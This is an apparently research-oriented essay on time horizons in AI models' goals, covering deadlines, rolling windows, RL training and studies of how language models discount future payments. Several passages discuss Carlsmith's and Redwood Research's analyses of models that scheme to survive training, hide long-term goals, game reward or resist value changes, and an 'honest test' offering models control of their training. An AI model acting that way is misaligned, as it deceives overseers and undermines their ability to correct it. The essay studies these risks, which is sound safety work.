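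People also seem to care less about when things happen in the world than about when things happen to themselves. Parfit is completely indifferent to his own past pain unless the memory is painful. Yet if he learned that his mother had suffered for months before she died, he would be greatly distressed, almost as much as if her suffering were still to come. He believes most people are like him. If that is right, it may be easier to give up time limits on our concern for others than to give up our relief that our own pain is over.

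### What reflection could lead an agent to do

The effect on the agent depends on which of these premises it accepts.

| Premise | Fixed deadline | Rolling horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No desire is open to rational criticism | stays | stays |
| Preferences should agree over time | stays | becomes a fixed deadline or loses its limit |
| A future reason is already a reason now | stays | loses its limit |
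| Delaying two options equally shouldn't change their ranking | loses its limit but may discount | loses its limit but may discount |
| Date and distance never matter in themselves | loses its limit unless the date marks a real difference | loses its limit |

An argument for dropping a rolling horizon can rest on weaker premises than an argument for dropping a fixed deadline. An agent could drop a rolling horizon simply to avoid conflicts between its present and later goals, but dropping a fixed deadline requires a claim about which outcomes deserve concern.

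Accepting a premise may also not be enough to change what the agent wants. In the interview, Parfit denies that beliefs about reasons necessarily motivate people. He cites Christine Korsgaard's example of someone who is too depressed to care about anything but could still believe that she had a reason to act. He suggests that most people have a standing desire to do what they believe they have reason to do, and that this desire could motivate them. An agent without this desire could agree that its deadline was arbitrary and go on acting as before.

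For steps after a fixed deadline, even a very weak desire to act on good reasons could be decisive. The server agent with a deadline of 31 December has no preference about what it will want in January, so the slightest desire of this kind would be enough for it to adopt an unbounded goal from 1 January. But replacing the disk before then would lose an hour of uptime in December, so the agent would do it only if its desire to act on good reasons outweighed that hour.

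## Which time limits training could produce and keep

Traders, self-editing and reflection all act on a goal that an agent already has. An AI model gets its goals from training, which runs the model through many episodes and adjusts its parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. These adjustments can favour one kind of time limit over another only if the two lead to different rewards.

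### Arguments for and against a limit

Goals may have no time limit by default. Carlsmith thinks it would take extra work to make a model indifferent to everything after a certain time. Developers may not know how to do this, and they may not want to if they hope the model will care about long-term results.

Suppose developers train a model to collect gold coins. It could learn the goal of getting coins in this episode or the goal of getting coins over all time. Until it learns that other episodes exist, both goals may lead to the same behaviour and the same reward, so something else, perhaps simplicity, must determine which one it learns. Carlsmith suggests that the unlimited goal may be simpler in some sense, and that gradient descent, the method that adjusts the model's parameters, may favour simpler goals. A model with a simpler goal could even earn slightly more reward, because more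 of its capacity would be free for finding coins.

He also compares training with evolution. Evolution has run for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected people for the effects of their actions in a trillion years, yet some people care about those effects.

However, training adjusts the model only in response to what happens within the episode, so it never directly rewards concern for anything later. It also penalises that concern whenever the model gives up reward in the episode to act on it. For example, a model that writes the letter instead of solving its maths problem scores badly. Even a model that never gives up reward in this way may waste effort thinking about the distant future.

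Both arguments can be right, since the first is about which goals a model is likely to form and the second is about which of them training removes. Which argument matters more depends partly on how often the model can trade reward in the episode for something later. If it gives up 1 unit of reward in one episode out of 1,000, its average reward per episode falls by only 0.001, which may be too little to change the goal.

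Longer episodes don't weaken the second argument. Carlsmith points out that month-long episodes don't directly give a model any more reason to care about the year five trillion than five-minute episodes do. He still suspects that longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to predicting and weighing distant consequences.

Developers may also want a goal that outlasts the episode. They can't train a model on many year-long attempts to raise a company's profits, so they might reward actions that look likely to raise profits over the year. If this works, the model will care about results that training never measured. But the developers' judgement is a noisy substitute for measured results. They may not be able to tell whether a promising plan will also cause serious harm, so they can't easily distinguish a model that cares about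 avoiding such harm from one that doesn't.

### A 20-step window in a 100-step episode

Suppose each episode lasts 100 steps and training adds up the reward from every step. At step k, a model with a rolling horizon of N = 20 counts the reward from steps k to k+19.

| Deciding at step | Window | Steps of the episode still to come but not counted | Steps counted after the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
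| 1 | 1–20 | 80 | 0 |
| 50 | 50–69 | 31 | 0 |
| 81 | 81–100 | 0 | 0 |
| 82 | 82–101 | 0 | 1 |
| 90 | 90–109 | 0 | 9 |
| 100 | 100–119 | 0 | 19 |

In a 100-step episode, a 20-step rolling window that includes the current step matches the rest of the episode only at step 81. Before then it is too short, and from step 82 it extends past the end of the episode. A rolling limit therefore doesn't confine a model's goals to the episode. The same is true of any window of two steps or more, because at step 100 it includes step 101.

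A deadline at step 100 has no such overlap, but a calendar deadline would cause a different problem in training. If the date fell at the end of the first episode, the model would have no preferences in the second, so it would probably perform badly there and training would change it. Training over many episodes therefore favours a reset deadline, with a new limit for each episode. A calendar deadline long after training, such as the end of 2040, would earn the same reward as an unbounded goal unless the model had a chance to affect what happens after that date.

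A model that remembers nothing from earlier episodes might count its steps from 1 each time and care about everything up to step 100. In training, this is equivalent to a reset deadline. But if a session in use went past step 100, the model that counts to 100 would stop caring what happened next, while a model with a reset deadline might treat the extra steps as a new period.

### When training can tell the goals apart

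Suppose the model can sometimes give up 1 unit of reward now for 3 units later, and that the later units are real even if they arrive after the episode ends. Assume for now that the model doesn't know its choices may lead training to change its goal.

| Offer | Deadline at step 100 | Rolling horizon of 20 | Unbounded | Choice that earns more in the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At step 10, for 3 units at step 20 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accept |
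| At step 10, for 3 units at step 60 | accepts | refuses | accepts | accept |
| At step 90, for 3 units at step 105 | refuses | accepts | accepts | refuse |
| At step 90, for 3 units at step 150 | refuses | refuses | accepts | refuse |

The rolling-horizon model loses 2 units by refusing the second offer and 1 unit by accepting the third. No single window length would fix both mistakes, because the model needs a window of at least 51 steps to accept the second offer and at most 15 steps to refuse the third. Training that includes enough offers of both kinds favours a limit that gets closer as the episode goes on, as a deadline does.

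If training includes only offers like the first, the model earns the same reward with any of the three goals. This happens whenever its actions affect only the next 19 steps and nothing after the episode. Resetting the environment after every episode removes most effects beyond that episode, so an unbounded goal rarely gives the model a reason to sacrifice reward. A model with a rolling horizon can still lose reward in such an environment by ignoring the later part of the episode.

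The training algorithm also affects which time limit an agent learns. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent can, each day, either take 1 unit of reward or give 10 units to the next day's agent. If each day is an episode, an agent that cares only about the current episode takes the 1 unit, while one with a two-day window gives the 10. Simple agents trained with policy gradients, a common method that directly makes rewarded actions more likely, learn to take the 1 unit.

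Q-learning keeps an estimate of how much reward follows each action. It sometimes produces agents that give the 10 units almost 90 per cent of the time, even when its calculation ignores later days. As Carlsmith understands it, an agent that usually gives also usually receives 10 units from the day before. Those units raise its estimate of the reward for giving, although today's gift didn't cause them. Developers could therefore set the same one-day limit in two algorithms and get different behaviour.

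### Once the model understands its training

Developers can add the offers that are missing from ordinary training. Carlsmith suggests letting the coin collector trade coins in the episode for more coins later, and training it not to accept. He is optimistic about using this method before the model has situational awareness, an understanding that it is in training and of how training works. After that, a model whose goal is coins over all time may refuse the trade to keep its goal from being changed, so its choices look like those of a model with a deadline.

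A rolling-horizon model has a much weaker reason to hide its goal. Suppose training changes the model after step 100 and the next episode starts at step 101. At step 90, the model's window includes nine steps of that next episode. Accepting the third offer gains it 2 units overall, so it refuses only if it expects to lose more than 2 units in those nine steps because of the change. Developers could make hiding even less attractive by offering the model, at step 82, 3 units at step 101, because its window would then include only one step of the next episode.

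Training might also lengthen a goal's time limit because a longer limit leads the model to scheme, which can raise its reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that wants to satisfy its curiosity within the episode, although this doesn't earn the most reward. If its curiosity had no time limit, the model might seek high reward to survive training and pursue its curiosity later. But gradient descent makes tiny changes, each of which generally has to raise reward. A slightly longer limit may not do so if the model still can't escape being changed within that time.

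Carlsmith compares this with a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. A tiny change to the man's brain seems unlikely to make him care mostly about the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule out such a path in a model, because training can adjust a huge number of parameters, and people have been wrong before about what small improvements can achieve, as when they claimed that eyes couldn't evolve.

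The 100-step example suggests that the window could grow without scheming at every stage. If training includes investments that pay off after 20, 21, 22 steps and so on, each extra step in the window raises reward, so the window could grow until it was as long as the episode. At step 100, it would then extend 99 steps past the end of the episode. Only offers near the end of the episode would discourage this growth, and training might contain few of them.

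### Tokens, steps and dates

Carlsmith measures episodes in calendar time. A model may measure time differently, for example by counting simulated steps, clicks or tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes). These units don't correspond to fixed lengths of calendar time, because training can pause, a simulation can run at different speeds, and a user can wait a week before replying.

Suppose a model produces 50 tokens a second and cares about what happens until it has produced another 1,000. That window lasts 20 seconds if the model writes without stopping, but just over a week if the user takes a week to reply after the first 500 tokens. Developers who saw the model ignore everything more than 20 seconds ahead during training could be surprised by how far ahead it planned once deployed.

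The model may also be able to change the length of such a window. If it wants the server to stay up for as many days as possible before it uses up its 1,000 tokens, it can fit more days into the window by writing less each day. A limit of 31 December gives it no such reason to write less.

Carlsmith thinks the difference between model time and calendar time makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if its limit works in calendar time. But in his example of a model that cares only about giving an honest reply, the goal's limit works in any unit of time, however long the user takes to read the reply.

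### Whether a policy can see the clock

To follow a deadline exactly, a policy (the rule a trained system uses to choose actions) generally needs the remaining time as an input. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, found that researchers often left this input out. They illustrate the problem with an agent that can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. After jumping, it is trapped and loses 1 at every remaining step.

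In a ten-step episode, the best plan is to wait until step 10 and then jump, which earns 1 unit. An agent that knows the time can learn this plan, but one that doesn't must follow the same rule at every step. It ends up with −8 units if it always jumps and 0 if it never jumps.

If the trap really lasted beyond the episode, a naive agent with a three-step window would never jump either. Jumping at once would give it 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 unit, so at every step it would plan to wait until the last step of its window. An unbounded agent would also stay put, and only the agent with the deadline would earn the unit. If nothing exists after step 10, all three agents can earn the unit, provided they know when the end comes.

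Pardo and colleagues found similar behaviour in a simulated hopping robot. When the robot's policy knew the time left, it learned to dive forward at the end to gain extra distance. This earned more reward within the time limit, but the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

For tasks that should continue after the time limit, "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" recommends that when training stops an episode early, the algorithm add its own estimate of the reward that would have followed. With this method, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million. So a short training episode doesn't have to produce a policy with an equally short limit, because the result also depends on whether the algorithm treats the end of the episode as the end of the task.

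To an agent that can't see the clock, the end of an episode may seem random. Pardo and colleagues point out that if the agent stays in one place throughout an episode of T steps, the episode seems to end there with probability 1/T at each step. For T = 100, this constant 1 per cent chance is equivalent to geometric discounting with γ = 0.99. A hard deadline in training can therefore look to the agent like gradual discounting with no cut-off. This is only approximate, because the apparent chance of ending changes with the agent's behaviour.

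Consistency problems arise when a policy without a clock uses non-geometric weights. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) examines an earlier method for hyperbolic discounting that averages the forecasts of several geometric discounters. The method uses the same average at every step, so the agent's objective starts again each time. The paper describes this as resetting the agent's "time zero".

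For example, an agent might discount rewards by the equal average of two discounters with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Its weights on rewards now and after one, two and three steps are then 1, 0.70, 0.53 and 0.43. At the start, it prefers 1 unit after three steps, worth 0.43, to 0.75 units after two, worth 0.40. Two steps later, it applies the same weights starting from the current step, so the 0.75 units are worth 0.75 and the 1 unit is worth only 0.70, and the agent takes the smaller reward.

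To keep the original plan, the agent must change the weights in the average as time passes. After two steps, the patient discounter's weight has shrunk to 0.81 and the impatient one's to 0.25, so the patient one should get about 76 per cent of the total weight. The 1 unit is then worth 0.81, and the agent still waits.

Moghimi and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 Atari video games, training three agents per game. The method that kept the original objective did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent. Giving the other agent the time as an input, without changing its objective, didn't close the gap. The experiment used hyperbolic weights, but a policy that maximises the next 20 rewards at every step has the same problem.

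### Models that seek reward

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers models whose goal is to get high reward or otherwise do well in the selection process. One kind aims for reward on the current episode, a goal with a reset deadline. Another aims only for a high return on its current action, meaning the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it.

Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of an episode. The return for every action then equals the return for the whole episode, so the two goals lead to the same behaviour and training can't favour one over the other. Even when rewards come at several steps, the actions don't have to conflict. Redwood Research notes that with geometric discounting, a model at one step has no reason to constrain its choice at the next.

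How long such a model's limit lasts depends on what it thinks an episode is. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. If developers separately reward a model for confessing its mistakes, the confession is a new episode even if it comes straight after the work. Several conversations can also form one episode if their results determine a shared reward. A model that expects its reward after a single short task has little time to seize control, while one that thinks its whole deployment is one episode has much more.

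One proposed way to find such a limit is an "honest test". Developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training in an isolated setting, where it can set its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about the current episode should accept, even if the developers then won't deploy it, while a model that wants influence during deployment should refuse. But a model may also refuse because it doesn't believe the offer, and training against models that accept may teach them not to believe it.

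Even if training produces a time limit, it may not last. Redwood Research thinks a model's short-term goals would probably give way to long-term ones when the model reflects on its goals, because long-term goals give it more reason to influence what it will want later. A small concern for the long term could also gain influence once the model has satisfied most of its short-term goals.

Carlsmith is less sure that reflection would extend a model's goals. A model might start with a jumble of habits and desires and decide on reflection that it really wants coins over all time. But some people do difficult work without reflecting on their goals like this, and many who do reflect still choose to focus on the short term. If most of a model's desires concern things within the episode, they may still do so after reflection has made them more orderly. Redwood Research's argument is strongest when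 the model already has some long-term goal, since reflection would otherwise have no such goal to strengthen.

### How language models choose between sooner and later

Researchers have tried to measure how existing models weigh the future, mostly by asking them to choose between payments. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used payments of up to $1,000 and delays of one month to 50 years. All the models it tested discounted the future more steeply than people do.

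*Utility Engineering* (2025) had models compare $1,000 now with larger amounts after 1 to 60 months. It used the amounts they treated as equal to $1,000 now to plot how quickly the weight they gave to money fell with delay. GPT-4o's curve was close to hyperbolic, and geometric discounting fitted it poorly. Among the models tested, hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better. The main analysis excluded models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

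*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment on people to test whether prompts could change language models' choices between earlier and later payments. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later payments when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Both models only partly adjusted their choices to the identity or location of the person described.

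Two studies from 2026 found less regular behaviour. *Sparks of Rationality* asked models to choose between smaller payments sooner and larger ones later, using amounts of about $25, $55 and $85. A consistent discounter should become more willing to wait as the extra payment grows and less willing as the delay grows. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, didn't follow this pattern.

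Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a 27-question test that psychologists use with people. They fitted the hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + k·delay) to the answers, where k here is the discount rate. The models had rates below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. With the delay in days, a payment 30 days away keeps at least 87 per cent of its value for the models and about 72 per cent for people. This is the opposite of the 2024 result, but the studies used different models, questions and delays, so they don't show that models have become more patient.

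In a second experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the ten-year option in 47 to 53 per cent of cases, largely because of the order of the options. Only commercial models, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. Some of the smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a simple rule that failed with longer deadlines.

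They also found that Qwen3-4B's internal activity represents time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. Adding a suitable pattern to that activity multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. This shows that the model's preference between short-term and long-term answers is easy to change, but not that it has a lasting goal with either kind of limit.

### Comparing the answers with a cut-off

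None of these results looks like a rolling horizon. A model with a two-year window would choose $1,001 later over $1,000 now for any delay within the window, and would turn down any amount that came after it. GPT-4o's curve instead falls gradually. But a model with a sharp cut-off might not have appeared in the main results of *Utility Engineering*, because no payment beyond the cut-off would be large enough to give a point on its curve.

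Even a sharp cut-off wouldn't show which kind of limit a model had if all the questions were set on the same day. Like Halevy with his students, a researcher would have to ask about the same payments twice, changing only the date on which the model is supposed to choose. Take a choice between $1,000 on 1 March and $1,200 on 1 May:

| Model | Asked on 1 January | Asked on 15 February |
|---|---|---|
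| Deadline of 31 March | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Rolling horizon of 90 days | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| Unbounded, equal weights | $1,200 | $1,200 |

A hyperbolic discounter could switch in the other direction, from $1,200 to $1,000. The published results don't include this test.

A model's choices between imaginary payments would be weak evidence about its goals, even if the choices were clear. The model may be repeating what people say about money, or working out what would suit the user. It may also value money only as a means to something else. For example, people who expect to earn interest prefer to be paid sooner, even if they care equally about every year.

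The effects of wording and order are another reason for caution, though *Utility Engineering* argues that a model may be indifferent between two options if it always chooses the first one listed, or always the second. GPT-4o chose whichever came first when offered $3,000 or a car, but consistently preferred the car to $1,000 and $10,000 to the car. Averaging over both orders accounted better for the models' other choices. If the same explanation applies to Qwen3-4B, it was indifferent between an investment that would pay out before the deadline and one that wouldn't. It may not have worked out what the deadline meant, which would be a limit on its foresight rather than on its concern.

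The commercial models' success shows that they can follow a deadline in a prompt, but not that they have one of their own. Some of *Utility Engineering*'s other questions come closer to testing this, because they are about future changes to a model's own values. Larger models were less willing to accept such changes. Taken literally, these answers express a concern that extends beyond the conversation, but the paper says they don't show that current models actively resist being changed.

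Actions in which a model gives up reward, as in the offers near the end of the 100-step episode, would be better evidence than its answers. But if the model understands that developers may change it because of its choices, both its actions and its answers become harder to interpret. For example, a model with an unbounded goal could have a reason to choose the earlier reward, to avoid being changed.
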